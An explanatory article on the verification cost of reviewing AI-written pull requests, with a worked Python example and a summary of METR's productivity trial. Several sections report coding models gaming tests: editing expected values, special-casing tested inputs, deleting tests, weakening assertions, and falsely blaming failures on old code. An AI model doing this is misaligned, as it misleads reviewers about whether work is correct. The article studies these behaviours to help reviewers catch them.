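# The cost of reviewing AI-written code that passes its tests but may be wrong

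## What code review is and why AI-written code strains it

In code review, a programmer reads someone else's proposed change to a program before the change goes in. Its formal history starts in 1976, when Michael Fagan of IBM described a staged inspection process that took up to three percent of a project's total effort, according to *The End of Code Review* (2026). In today's lighter version, reviewers read on screen when they have time and comment next to the lines in question. Teams also use automated tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the actual and expected outputs.

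Since about 2025, many of the changes awaiting review have come from coding agents, AI systems that edit files, run commands and can submit their work with little supervision. These changes tend to look finished and often pass the tests, but some are wrong or of no use to the project, and someone has to find out which. The verification cost is the human time spent checking whether a change does what its author says it does, excluding the time spent writing or repairing it.

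### One change, from issue to merge

Suppose an online shop ignores the second discount code when a customer enters two. Someone describes the problem in an issue, an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests. A developer takes on the issue or hands it to a coding agent. Either one makes a branch, which is a separate version of the code to work in, then rewrites the pricing function and adds a test. The test applies codes for 10% and 20% off to a $100 basket and checks that the price is $72.

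The author then opens a pull request (PR), a proposal to bring the branch into the main code. *About pull requests*, a help page on the code-hosting site GitHub, lists what reviewers find there: the description and discussion, the history of the edits, the results of automated checks, and the diff, a line-by-line display of what the change adds, removes or alters. The checks come from continuous integration (CI), which automatically runs the project's tests on each proposed change and again whenever the author pushes new edits. For the shop, a green result means that the new test and all the old ones pass.

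People then review the change. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process: the author or a software tool picks the reviewers, the reviewers comment on particular lines, and the author revises the change until the reviewers accept or reject it. At Google, a change needs three separate approvals, one of them for correctness and comprehension, according to the company's book on software engineering. In many projects, a maintainer, who is responsible for the project, decides which changes to merge (accept into the main code).

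An AI pull request is one that a coding agent wrote wholly or mostly, and it is not always labeled. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* that reviewers rarely know how each line was written, so they infer it from disclosures, descriptions and how the contributor answers questions. Researchers who count AI pull requests have a similar problem, and they use different methods to identify them.

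### What review is for

In a 2013 study at Microsoft, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers and testers, and 44% ranked finding defects as their first reason for reviewing code. Bacchelli and Bird also sorted 570 review comments by hand. Only 14% concerned defects, about half as many as concerned readability, unused code and better coding practice. Most of the defect comments were about small logic errors, such as a wrong condition, and five of them were about security.

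*The End of Code Review*, which argues that coding agents supersede human inspection, draws on this record. It also cites a later Microsoft study, which stated more bluntly that code reviews "do not find bugs", at least not the deep ones. But the share of comments that concern bugs doesn't show what fraction of bugs reviewers catch, because it leaves out the ones they miss. One comment in a hundred can also stop a serious failure.

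Few comments were about defects because reviewers had trouble understanding the code. Reviewers told Bacchelli and Bird that understanding the change was their main difficulty, and one tester said it took most of the reviewing time. Of those surveyed, 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review. Finding defects also required more understanding than any other purpose of review. Some reviewers in a hurry evidently commented on formatting, which they could do without understanding the code.

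Review also spreads knowledge of the code. A colleague who has read the discount code can repair it when its author is away, and one manager in the Microsoft study wanted review to groom "backup developers" for code that only one or two experts knew. Review also establishes who is responsible for the code. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) describes it as a way for teams to distribute responsibility, and some of its respondents expected people to keep reviewing AI-generated code because of legal exposure. A tool cannot bear responsibility. If a team merges whatever passes CI, then even when the code is correct, nobody has learned how it works and no particular person has vouched for it.

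### Why passing the tests is weak evidence

A test checks one case. The shop's new test checks the price of one basket with one pair of codes, but not what happens with three codes or with a code for $5 off. In general, let *f(x)* be the program's output on input *x* and *g(x)* the output people want. A suite with inputs *x₁, …, xₙ* checks that *f(xᵢ) = g(xᵢ)* for those *n* inputs, so any program that gives the wanted output on them will pass, whatever it does on other inputs.

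Researchers knew before coding agents existed that a patch could pass its tests and still be wrong. Automated program repair, the older field that builds software to fix bugs, had already produced such patches, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes. The same problem appeared in SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark that gives a model real issues from public projects and runs tests on its fixes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that when researchers strengthened the benchmark's tests in 2025, they found 36 under-tested tasks and 345 patches that the old tests had wrongly accepted. The paper advises treating a passing patch as a hypothesis about correctness.

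*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap for a recent model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of 500 SWE-bench issues. An AI auditor then tried to write a new test for each passing patch that the patch would fail and the known correct fix would pass. It succeeded for just under a third of the passing patches, which lowered the model's score to 58.2%. Some of the differences these tests exposed may not matter to the person who filed the issue, since two acceptable fixes can behave differently in a case nobody specified. Somebody still has to judge which differences matter.

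Ma and colleagues also gave the model a correct formal specification, a mathematical statement of the required behaviour, along with software to check code against it. The pass rate on the hidden tests rose to about 95%, and nearly all of the solutions that passed were also formally verified. Part of the gain came because the specification showed where the fix belonged, but the result still suggests that many failures start with requirements that the issue left vague and the tests never covered.

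Benchmarks at least keep their tests out of the model's reach. In an ordinary pull request, the tests usually sit in the same repository as the code, and the author can edit both. Sometimes the tests need to change, as when the shop changes its discount rules and the old expected prices no longer apply. But CI shows the same pass for a change that weakens the tests as for one that meets them. Google's public guide for reviewers, in the copy that Advinans hosts, states that "Tests do not test themselves".

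Coding agents also write many of the new tests, and these can be less thorough than they look. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) compared agents' tests with developers' own by planting small faults in the code. The agent set-up that most often produced passing tests did so on 82.8% of tasks, but only 33.8% of tasks had a passing test that also caught every planted fault the developers' test caught. The gaps were often small, as a passing test caught 91% of those faults on average. A nearly complete test gives a reviewer little sign of what it misses.

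The way companies train coding models is another reason to review their code carefully. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely in future. For code, the reward usually comes from tests. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, describes the standard set-up, in which the model gets an issue that a public project has already fixed, along with the code from before the fix, and earns the reward if the tests for the real fix pass. Anything else that makes those tests pass earns the same reward, including deleting a test or making the program exit early with a success signal. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains that rewarding answers that pass the check but fail the task reinforces them. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) demonstrates this on logic puzzles in which a model must work out a rule from examples. Models trained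 this way often listed the answer for each example instead of finding the rule, while models without this training did not, and a stricter checker during training removed the shortcut. Puzzles differ from pull requests, so this is evidence for the mechanism but not much evidence of how often reviewers encounter it. The habit may also persist, since Qi, Wright and colleagues warn in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* that it is very hard to remove when a lab uses very large amounts of reinforcement learning.

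### Four reasons to turn down a change that passes

Test gaming means making the tests pass without doing the task. In the shop's case, the author might alter an old test so that it expects the wrong price. Or the pricing function might return $72 for a $100 basket with those two codes, but still fail to apply the second code in every other case. This second method is called special-casing, which means writing code that gives the right output only for the tested inputs.

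An ordinary error is a mistake in a sincere attempt, including one that the tests miss. For example, the new function might combine percentages correctly but treat "$5 off" as 5%. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix to a mail product that solved the reported problem but broke the way people view mail "like 99% of the time". The team noticed only after the merge. The researchers also surveyed 2,590 developers at the same large software company, and 27% of those who answered the question said they encountered subtly incorrect code in at least half of their reviews. Asked how this had changed since AI-assisted coding arrived, 40% said it had become more common and 26% said it had become rarer.

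Gaming and ordinary error are easy to confuse because both can pass a weak test. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes them in a training experiment. Zhang trained small models on simple programming tasks with about three tests each, then ran roughly a hundred more tests per task to find programs that had earned the training reward but failed the stricter suite. In the main model, about 48% of these 2,821 cases were real bugs, and the rest came from quirks of the test suites. The wrong programs looked like honest attempts. The models already produced such programs before this training, and did not produce them more often over 400 training steps. So rewarding wrong code does not always teach gaming. However, the models were tiny by current standards, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

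Code can also work but be too poor in quality or fit for the project to accept. The author may have written a new rounding function when the shop already has one, or spread the fix over twenty files. In the same survey, 33% of developers said that at least half the time they saw code that broke the project's architectural or stylistic conventions. It is harder to blame AI for this problem, because 33% said it had grown since AI-assisted coding began and 34% said it had shrunk.

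A missing explanation can hold up even a correct and tidy change. If nobody can say why the discount function now also affects shipping costs, the reviewer must either work out the reason or reject the change. Rahman and colleagues distinguish correctness from "reviewability", which is whether a pull request has enough context and evidence for a reviewer, and someone accountable for it. Among the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed, 49% said that authors who could not explain or justify a change had become more common and 26% said less common, a wider margin than for subtly incorrect code. These answers come from one company and rely on memory, which is unreliable for judging trends, but they suggest that wrong code is only part of the problem.

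A pull request can have several of these faults, and a reviewer cannot always tell gaming from ordinary error. A model might write a function that handles only the tested case because it exploited the test or because it misread the issue, and the diff may look identical. Either way, the reviewer checks whether the author altered the tests, whether the code handles only the tested cases, and whether the change fixes the issue.

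### Cheap to write, slow to read

An agent can produce a change like the shop's with very little human effort, but reading it has not become easier to the same degree. The median developer in the survey by Newman and colleagues already spent six to ten hours a week on review. A reviewer who has eight hours a week and spends half an hour on each pull request can review sixteen. If agents double the number arriving, the reviewer must either spend fifteen minutes on each or leave sixteen waiting. Rahman and colleagues describe the same imbalance as a question of who does the work, since an author who skips the explanation and the checking leaves both to the reviewer.

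AI authorship also removes some of the shortcuts that made review manageable. A reviewer learns over time that one colleague is careful with dates and another forgets error handling, and reads their code accordingly. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) argues that this fails for language models because their competence is uneven. Their changes also tend to be larger than a person's and span more files, and they are written with the same apparent confidence throughout, so the reviewer has no cue about where to look hardest. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) note in *Plausible Is Not Enough* that even when the tests pass, a reviewer may not know whether the submitter understands the code or whether the tests that came with it mean much.

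AI can also review code, and some people expect that to solve the problem. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, analysed practitioners' blog posts and Reddit threads and found them sharply split, with some calling human review the new bottleneck and others calling it unnecessary. The evidence so far does not show the bottleneck going away. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 82% of developers had used AI to help them review, and most thought it had made their reviews faster and better. Yet those who used it reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume. That may be because the most overloaded reviewers were the most likely to use AI, so it does not prove that the tools fail to help, but it does mean that people are still reading a lot of code.

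Reviewers do some of that reading to catch models that game their tests. But a team whose models never did so would still have to look for ordinary mistakes, judge whether the code belongs in the project, and ask what it is for. How much reviewing time would that team save?

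## Three things to check when an AI-written change passes its tests

How much time an honest model would save a reviewer depends on which checks exist only to catch cheating. A small example helps to separate them. Suppose a project has a Python function, `parse_duration`, that converts a written duration to minutes. It should turn "1h30m" into 90, but it returns 60:

```python
def parse_duration(text):
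    hours = re.search(r"(\d+)h", text)     # a number followed by "h"
    minutes = re.search(r"(\d+)m", text)   # a number followed by "m"
    if hours:
        return int(hours[1]) * 60
    if minutes:
        return int(minutes[1])
    return 0
```

The project has two tests for this function. One expects 120 for "2h" and passes. The other expects 90 for "1h30m" and fails, so somebody asks a coding agent for a fix. The agent might submit any of the four patches below, all of which pass CI.

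Patch (a) leaves the function alone and changes the test's expected value:

```diff
- assert parse_duration("1h30m") == 90
+ assert parse_duration("1h30m") == 60
```

Patch (b) adds two lines at the top of the function:

```python
    if text == "1h30m":
        return 90
```

Patch (c) is a sincere rewrite of the whole body. Its pattern accepts hours with or without minutes, but it doesn't accept minutes alone, so "45m" now gives 0:

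```python
    match = re.fullmatch(r"(\d+)h(?:(\d+)m)?", text)
    if not match:
        return 0
    return int(match[1]) * 60 + int(match[2] or 0)
```

Patch (d) keeps the two original searches and adds up what they find:

```python
    total = 0
    if hours:
        total += int(hours[1]) * 60
    if minutes:
        total += int(minutes[1])
    return total
```

The table shows what the function returns after each patch. Of these three inputs, the tests cover only "1h30m".

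| | "1h30m" | "2h15m" | "45m" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 90 | 135 | 45 |
| (a) changed test | 60 | 120 | 45 |
| (b) special case | 90 | 120 | 45 |
| (c) sincere rewrite | 90 | 135 | 0 |
| (d) correct fix | 90 | 135 | 45 |

### Did the tests change?

A reviewer can find patch (a) just by reading the changes to the test files, because the diff shows the old and new expected values next to each other. GitHub's reviewer guide, *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*, puts this step before any reading of the application code. It also covers less obvious ways to get a pass, such as skipping a test, lowering the share of the code that tests must cover, or adding `|| true` to a test command, which makes the command report success even when the tests fail. The guide advises blocking any such change until the author justifies it. Microsoft (2025) also tells reviewers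 of AI-written code to guard against unnecessary changes to existing tests.

A reviewer can also restore the old test files and run them on the new code. With patch (a), the old test fails because the result is 60 instead of 90. Some reviewers report running AI-written changes on their own machines.

Running a test on the old code also helps when an agent skips a failing test and says it was already broken. In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten coding agents built features in stages, with hidden tests after each stage. In 367 stages the agent's own last test run failed, and in 321 of these the agent blamed something older or unrelated. It had checked by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321.

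Large diffs slow this check down because agents write so much test code. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) analysed 6,728 successful patches to SWE-bench issues by 18 models. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the original developer, but only 1.09 times as many outside the test files. Since 81.5% of the patches edited a test file, knowing that one has changed doesn't narrow the search much. The reviewer may be looking for one altered number among hundreds of new lines. Restoring the old tests avoids most of that reading, but if the change also renamed a function, the old tests fail for a harmless reason.

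A test edit can also be right. If the project bills its customers by the completed hour, perhaps `parse_duration` is supposed to return 60 for "1h30m", and patch (a) correctly repairs a wrong test. The diff looks the same whether the edit is right or wrong, so the reviewer has to learn what the function should return from the issue, the documentation or a colleague. An untouched test file doesn't show that a change is correct either, since (b), (c) and (d) all pass the old tests.

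### Does the code handle only the tested cases?

In patch (b), the text "1h30m" appears in both the test and the function. A reviewer can look for such overlaps by comparing the constants in the new code with those in the tests, then run the function on an input the tests don't use. On "2h15m", patch (b) returns 120 instead of 135.

The fresh input matters more than the search, because code can special-case a test without copying a whole value from it. An agent could write code that reads the hours correctly and then adds 30 whenever the text contains both hours and minutes. That code looks like a calculation, passes both tests, and gives the right answer for "2h30m". So the new input should differ from the tested one in every part. In a large change, the shortcut might also be far from the function, such as in a settings file or a table of saved results, and someone reading file by file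 may never connect the two.

To check a change with a new input, the reviewer needs a way to know the right answer. Mental arithmetic is enough for a duration, but a tax calculation may need a worked example from an expert or another program to compare with. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) had other programs to compare with because its agents were writing new versions of existing utilities. When the documentation and tests didn't answer a question, the human operator could run the same input through the original utility and see what it did.

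Constants can also raise false alarms. The correct fix contains the constant 60, which converts hours to minutes. The project's contracts might also define "half day" as 240 minutes, and correct code for that rule would compare the text with "half day" and return 240. That code would have the same form as patch (b). Its justification lies outside the code, so a reviewer who doesn't know the contracts has to ask.

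### Is the fix real?

For this check, the reviewer first works out what caused the bug. The original function returned as soon as it found hours, so it never read the minutes. The reviewer then looks at whether the change removes that cause. Patches (c) and (d) do, but (b) keeps the early return for every input except one. Finally, the reviewer tries inputs that the tests omit, especially ones that used to work. Patch (b) fails on "2h15m", while (c) handles that input correctly but fails on "45m".

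Patches (b) and (c) therefore fail the same check, and the reviewer doesn't need to know that one looks like a cheat and the other like an honest mistake. In both cases, the reviewer sends the change back to its author with an input and the correct output for it. Suspecting a cheat might reasonably make someone read the rest of the pull request more carefully, but this function is wrong either way. The check also catches (a), because the cause of the bug remains.

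The first two checks are therefore mostly quick ways to find particular faults. A team whose models never gamed a test could relax them a little, although people and models also edit tests wrongly in good faith. It would still need the third check, which is usually the slow one. GitHub's guide proposes a ten-minute routine that gives one minute to CI changes and three to following the most important path through the code from input to output, more than any other step. These figures are advice rather than measurements, but their order seems right.

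Faults like the one in (c) are common in agents' work. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the last, and ran hidden tests after every request. In nearly half of the chains that went wrong, the first failure was a regression, meaning that the agent broke something that had worked and that it hadn't been asked to change. AI judges classified the failures and often disagreed on the details, so the share is approximate. Such faults are also hard to see by reading the code. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which 34 practitioners and researchers found syntax errors in AI-written code easy to diagnose, but misunderstandings and omitted edge cases hard.

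Large diffs are hard to review because any changed block may alter behaviour somewhere. Goel and colleagues removed one block at a time from agents' patches and reran the tests. About 11% of the blocks weren't needed to pass, but 89% of those unneeded blocks changed what the program did, for example by hiding an error on a nearby input. Developers' own patches contained a similar share of unnecessary code, so the problem isn't specific to agents. A reviewer still has to find out whether anybody wants the extra behaviour, because the tests don't show that.

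A reviewer can still miss a bug with this check, by accepting a plausible but wrong explanation of the cause from the pull request's description, or by trying "2h15m", seeing 135 and approving patch (c). An odd result also isn't always a bug. If every duration in the project comes from a form that always fills in the hours, the function will never receive "45m" and patch (c) does no harm. Finding that out means tracing the function's inputs to their source, which takes knowledge of the project or time spent searching it.

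### Why the agent's own tests add little assurance

Agents often supply new tests along with a patch, but these tests may repeat the agent's own mistake. Suppose the agent wrote patch (c) on the assumption that every duration must begin with hours. It might add one test that expects 185 for "3h05m" and another that expects 0 for "45m", treating the second input as invalid. Both tests would pass, but the second records the bug as intended behaviour and will fail if anyone later fixes the function.

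*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a common-mode failure, in which two things made from the same misunderstanding go wrong on the same inputs. If an agent misunderstands what the task requires, its program and its tests can agree with each other and both be wrong. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the first agent's misunderstanding, for instance by reading its code or explanation. Even then, two copies of the same model may misread a request in the same way.

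Using a second agent as a reviewer has not helped much either. Cuadron and Gupta asked their ten models to judge finished implementations, half of them right and half wrong, and the models gave the correct verdict 53% of the time.

A passing run of an agent's own tests can be weak evidence that its code is correct. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains, the agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. The published figures imply a failure rate of only about 9% for submissions without a passing run. Some of these failures are debatable, because an AI judge that re-examined the doubtful cases blamed the hidden test in about a sixth of all failures.

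The pattern also appears on the harder tasks set by Wang and colleagues. The new behaviour passed its hidden tests 52.7% of the time when a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, and 45.2% of the time when it ended with them failing. More thorough testing helped only somewhat. When the agent's checks covered every stated requirement, 45% of stages still failed. A check can cover the right behaviour but have the wrong expected result, like the test for "45m".

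#### Tests that cannot fail

Some tests would pass even if the code did nothing. A test that expects `parse_duration("")` to return 0 is reasonable, but it would still pass if someone replaced the whole function with `return 0`. *SWE Atlas* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write tests for a function that processes incoming mail, then replaced the function's body with `return 0`. Every check in those tests still passed, because the model had tested messages that the program had already seen, for which the correct result is to do nothing.

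In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to 240 open-source projects. They removed the human-written tests, had three coding agents write new ones, and then replaced the functions under test with stubs that do nothing. Some of each agent's tests still passed. The share that passed was lowest in Python and highest in Rust, and Claude Code had the highest share on average. A reviewer can check a suspicious test the same way, by emptying the function it tests and seeing whether the test fails.

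Estimates of how often this happens in real pull requests depend on how researchers count. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files by five agents and reported that 80.2% contained weak assertions or none. That figure overstates the problem, because the analysis covered only added lines, and an edited file may already have contained good assertions. Among newly created test files, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The data end in July 2025, which is old for this technology.

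People write such tests too. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared merged pull requests with and without signs of agent involvement in 391 Java projects, up to April 2026. Of the tests added with an agent's help, 6.4% had no explicit check on the result, compared with 10.6% of those people added alone. Part of the gap may be because people more often put their checks in separate helper functions, which the method didn't count. Still, the comparison gives no reason to think that agents are worse than people at including checks. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) also found only a slight tendency for agents to write weaker assertions than people.

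#### Tests that replace too much

A mock stands in for a part of the program that a test would otherwise run, such as a database. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, but those tests don't check the real part. If a test of a booking page replaces `parse_duration` with a mock that always returns 90, it will pass with any of the four patches.

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) covers 1.2 million commits (saved sets of edits) from 2025 in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Among commits that touched tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. Milanese and colleagues detected no such difference when they compared tests within the same Java projects, though their estimate was imprecise. The results may differ because of the languages, or because agents are more popular in projects that already use a lot of mocks.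 Reviewers can reasonably look out for mocks in an agent's tests, but the evidence that agents overuse them is mixed.

#### Good tests of the wrong behaviour

By some measures, agents' tests are very good. Pasternak and colleagues planted small faults in the projects' code and found that the agents' tests caught more of them than the human-written tests did, although the difference was smaller on larger projects. In a similar study of successful SWE-bench patches by Goel and colleagues, the tests that agents had added caught 68% of the planted faults, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files and 77% for the benchmark's own tests.

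These findings are compatible with the poor results against hidden tests, because both studies started from code that already worked. An agent that writes tests by looking at working code will mostly record correct behaviour, and the tests will protect that behaviour from later damage. If the code is wrong, equally thorough tests may protect the mistake. Pasternak and colleagues read the records of 675 test-writing runs and found signs of this kind of problem in 11% of them. In some runs, the agent recognised that the code was behaving wrongly but wrote tests that preserved the error anyway. In others, it weakened an assertion so much that the assertion no longer checked the intended property.

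The tests also take time to read. Claude Code typically wrote more than seven times as many tests as the projects' human authors, and each covered about a quarter as much code. A reviewer may read them all and learn little about whether the patch is right, but skipping them may mean missing a test that expects buggy behavior.

One easy check is to run the new tests on the old code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) applied this check to 30 merged fixes for slow code, on the grounds that a test that passes before the fix doesn't protect the fix. In its guide, GitHub asks reviewers to require a test that fails on the old behaviour. Agents seldom supply this evidence themselves. Goel and colleagues found that agents wrote most of their tests after the fix, and that few of these tests had a recorded run in which the test first failed and then passed.

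The filter has limits, since a test can fail on the old code for a reason unrelated to the issue, as *ExecCritic* (2026) points out. A good test can also cover too little. For example, the project's own test for "1h30m" fails on the original function and passes on both (b) and (c).

Better evidence comes from somewhere other than the agent, such as a user's real data or a test suite somebody else wrote. In the study of rewritten utilities, agents produced a version of make, the standard tool for building programs from source code, that passed every agent-written test. At first it could build little beyond a simple C program. Trying it on real software exposed missing features that took roughly another week to implement and debug.

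## The METR randomized trial and its follow-up

Checking AI-written code can use up the time the AI saved. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and risks of AI models, tested whether it does by timing the same kind of work with and without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. A second METR experiment, which began in August 2025, points towards a speedup, but so many developers avoided working without AI that METR considers the numbers unreliable.

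### How the trial worked

Sixteen developers took part, all regular contributors to open-source projects. Most of these projects were large and well known, such as scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and the main compiler for the Haskell language. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the average participant had worked on theirs for five years. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

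Each developer listed real tasks that their project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and split the larger ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

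Developers recorded their screens and reported how long they had worked on each task, including any revisions after a colleague reviewed the pull request. The colleague's time didn't count. The trial therefore covers how developers check code they have just asked an AI to write, before anyone else sees it. A maintainer reviewing a stranger's finished pull request probably has a harder job, because the trial's developers knew what they had asked for and knew the project well.

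Defining the tasks before randomly assigning them matters because AI can inflate other measures of output. Some earlier field experiments counted lines of code or pull requests, which can rise when people write wordier code or split their work into smaller pieces. Other experiments timed people on artificial tasks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites randomized trials in which developers worked 21% to 56% faster with AI. In the trial with the largest gain, developers built a very basic web server and could see the tests it had to pass. That task leaves out most of what makes a change to a million-line project hard to check.

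### The measured slowdown

METR defined the effect of AI as

*S* = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI disallowed] − 1

where E stands for the expected, or average, time. If AI halves the time, *S* is −50%, and if AI doubles it, *S* is +100%.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Simply dividing the two average times gives an *S* of 34%, but that overstates the slowdown, because the coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the model

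log *T* = *α* + *β*·*A* + *δ*·log *F* + *ε*

*T* is the actual time, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, *A* is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 otherwise, and *ε* is random variation. The model in effect compares tasks that developers expected to be equally long, and *β* measures the difference AI made. Converting back from logarithms gives *S* = *e^β* − 1, which came to 19%.

A task that takes two hours without AI would therefore take about 2 hours and 23 minutes with it. METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of +2% to +39%, or about 2 to 47 extra minutes on such a task. The trial is fairly good evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but the size of the slowdown is uncertain.

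The developers had expected the opposite. Before starting, they forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they put the reduction at 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Yet the developers judged other aspects of their work reasonably well. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated well with the actual times. They could also tell roughly where AI would help, since it slowed them down only on tasks where they expected it to save less than a third of the time. But they were wrong about whether it helped overall. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made it seem quicker, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study ended.

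The same mistake could affect surveys about code review. Most of the developers who answered the survey by Newman, Bird and colleagues thought AI had made their reviews faster. They may have been right, but the trial's participants also sincerely believed AI had sped them up, when it had slowed them down.

### How much of the time went on checking

To find out how developers spent their time, METR had people watch 128 screen recordings totaling 143 hours and label what the developer was doing, to within about ten seconds. Becker and colleagues excluded recordings that were broken, that showed AI use on tasks where it wasn't allowed, or whose length didn't match the time the developer had reported. That left 74 recordings totaling 84 hours, 44 of which showed tasks where AI was allowed.

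In those 44 recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts, were idle somewhat more, and spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information.

On a two-hour task, 9% is about 11 minutes and 4% is about 5. But AI made the tasks longer, so the 9% applies to the longer time. If a task takes 120 minutes without AI and 143 with it, the slowdown is 23 minutes, and reviewing and cleaning up take about 13 of the 143. Without that work, and with everything else unchanged, the task would still take about 130 minutes, 10 more than without AI. So reviewing and cleaning up took a lot of time relative to the slowdown, but removing them would not have been enough to make AI worthwhile.

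This doesn't mean that checking caused 13 of the 23 extra minutes, because AI also saved some time on writing and searching. The new activities together must therefore have taken more than 23 minutes. Some of the time lost to bad output is also counted under other labels. When a developer rejects an answer, writes a new prompt and waits again, only the reading counts as reviewing.

The 9% includes time spent cleaning up the code, which is repair rather than verification, and excludes time spent running tests or trying out a program by hand, which the labellers put in separate categories. The excluded time probably didn't increase much with AI. Steve Newman (2025), in *Not So Fast*, adjusted METR's chart to account for tasks taking longer with AI and found that developers spent roughly the same amount of time on testing and debugging with or without it.

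A bigger worry is that many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing from the labelled recordings, as Newman learned from the researchers. The labellers started with the shorter recordings, partly to save money. The missing tasks may have involved proportionally more checking, or more prompting and waiting, so the 9% may not hold for them.

#### Gamed or mistaken?

The trial's labellers recorded whether the developer accepted or rejected a piece of AI output, including cases where the developer accepted it at first and later undid the change. They did not record whether rejected output was a special case that fooled the tests or an honest misunderstanding, so the 13 minutes can't be divided into time spent guarding against test gaming and time spent on everything else.

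The researchers mostly described problems other than gaming in the AI output. Nate Rush, one of the lead authors, told Fortune that even when the output was generally useful, most developers had to spend a lot of time cleaning it up to suit the project. A related METR update, *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, looked at agents' attempts at 18 real tasks from two large projects. The code often did what it was supposed to, but it couldn't easily be used as it was because of problems with test coverage, formatting or general quality. These observations don't rule out gaming, but they show that developers had plenty to clean up without it.

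### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear evidence about the other ten. The trial was too small to estimate how many minutes each factor added, and they describe this part of their work as speculative.

#### Unreliable output

The explanation most relevant to checking is that the AI's output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. That figure sounds worse than it is because, as Newman points out, it mixes agents' larger changes with autocomplete suggestions, and a developer can dismiss a bad autocomplete in a moment. But accepted suggestions often needed more work. All the developers said they modified AI-written code, and nine of the sixteen said they often had to make major changes. Twelve said they read every line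 of the AI code they used.

One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid everything and solved it without AI. Failed attempts like this can cancel out the time that successful ones save. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes by hand, and trying AI first takes 20 minutes of prompting, waiting and checking. The developer saves 40 minutes if the result is good but loses 20 if it is bad, because they still have to do the job by hand. AI then has to succeed a third of the time to break even, or two-thirds of the time if the attempt takes 40 minutes.

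The developer also has to check the good results, since they don't know in advance which ones are good. In *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, a talk about the trial, Becker (2025) suggested that AI might have to be right 95% to 99% of the time before developers could accept its suggestions quickly, without long verification. The trial didn't measure that threshold. A threshold near that range is plausible, though it surely depends on the consequences of a missed mistake. A developer might reasonably accept a 5% error rate in a throwaway script but not in a compiler.

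Reading every line was also more practical in early 2025, when developers usually asked for smaller pieces of code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, 140 of 202 respondents agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code their agents produced. If developers now read a smaller share of a larger output, their review time could stay the same while more mistakes get through.

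#### Knowledge the AI did not have

Three of the other explanations concern how well the developers, their projects and the tools suited one another. One is that the developers knew their projects extremely well, so AI had less to offer them. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they had done before and less on tasks where they needed to look things up. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change, thought AI had saved three hours. Another said there was "no way" an agent could do better than the dedicated maintainer of a very specialized part of the code.

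Much of what these developers knew had never been written down. One of them gave the example of a line that looks unnecessary but has to stay because some old data depends on it. The model lacks this kind of knowledge, and it's hard to put all of it into a prompt. Checking is also harder to delegate, because a reviewer who didn't know about the old data would have no reason to object if an agent deleted the line.

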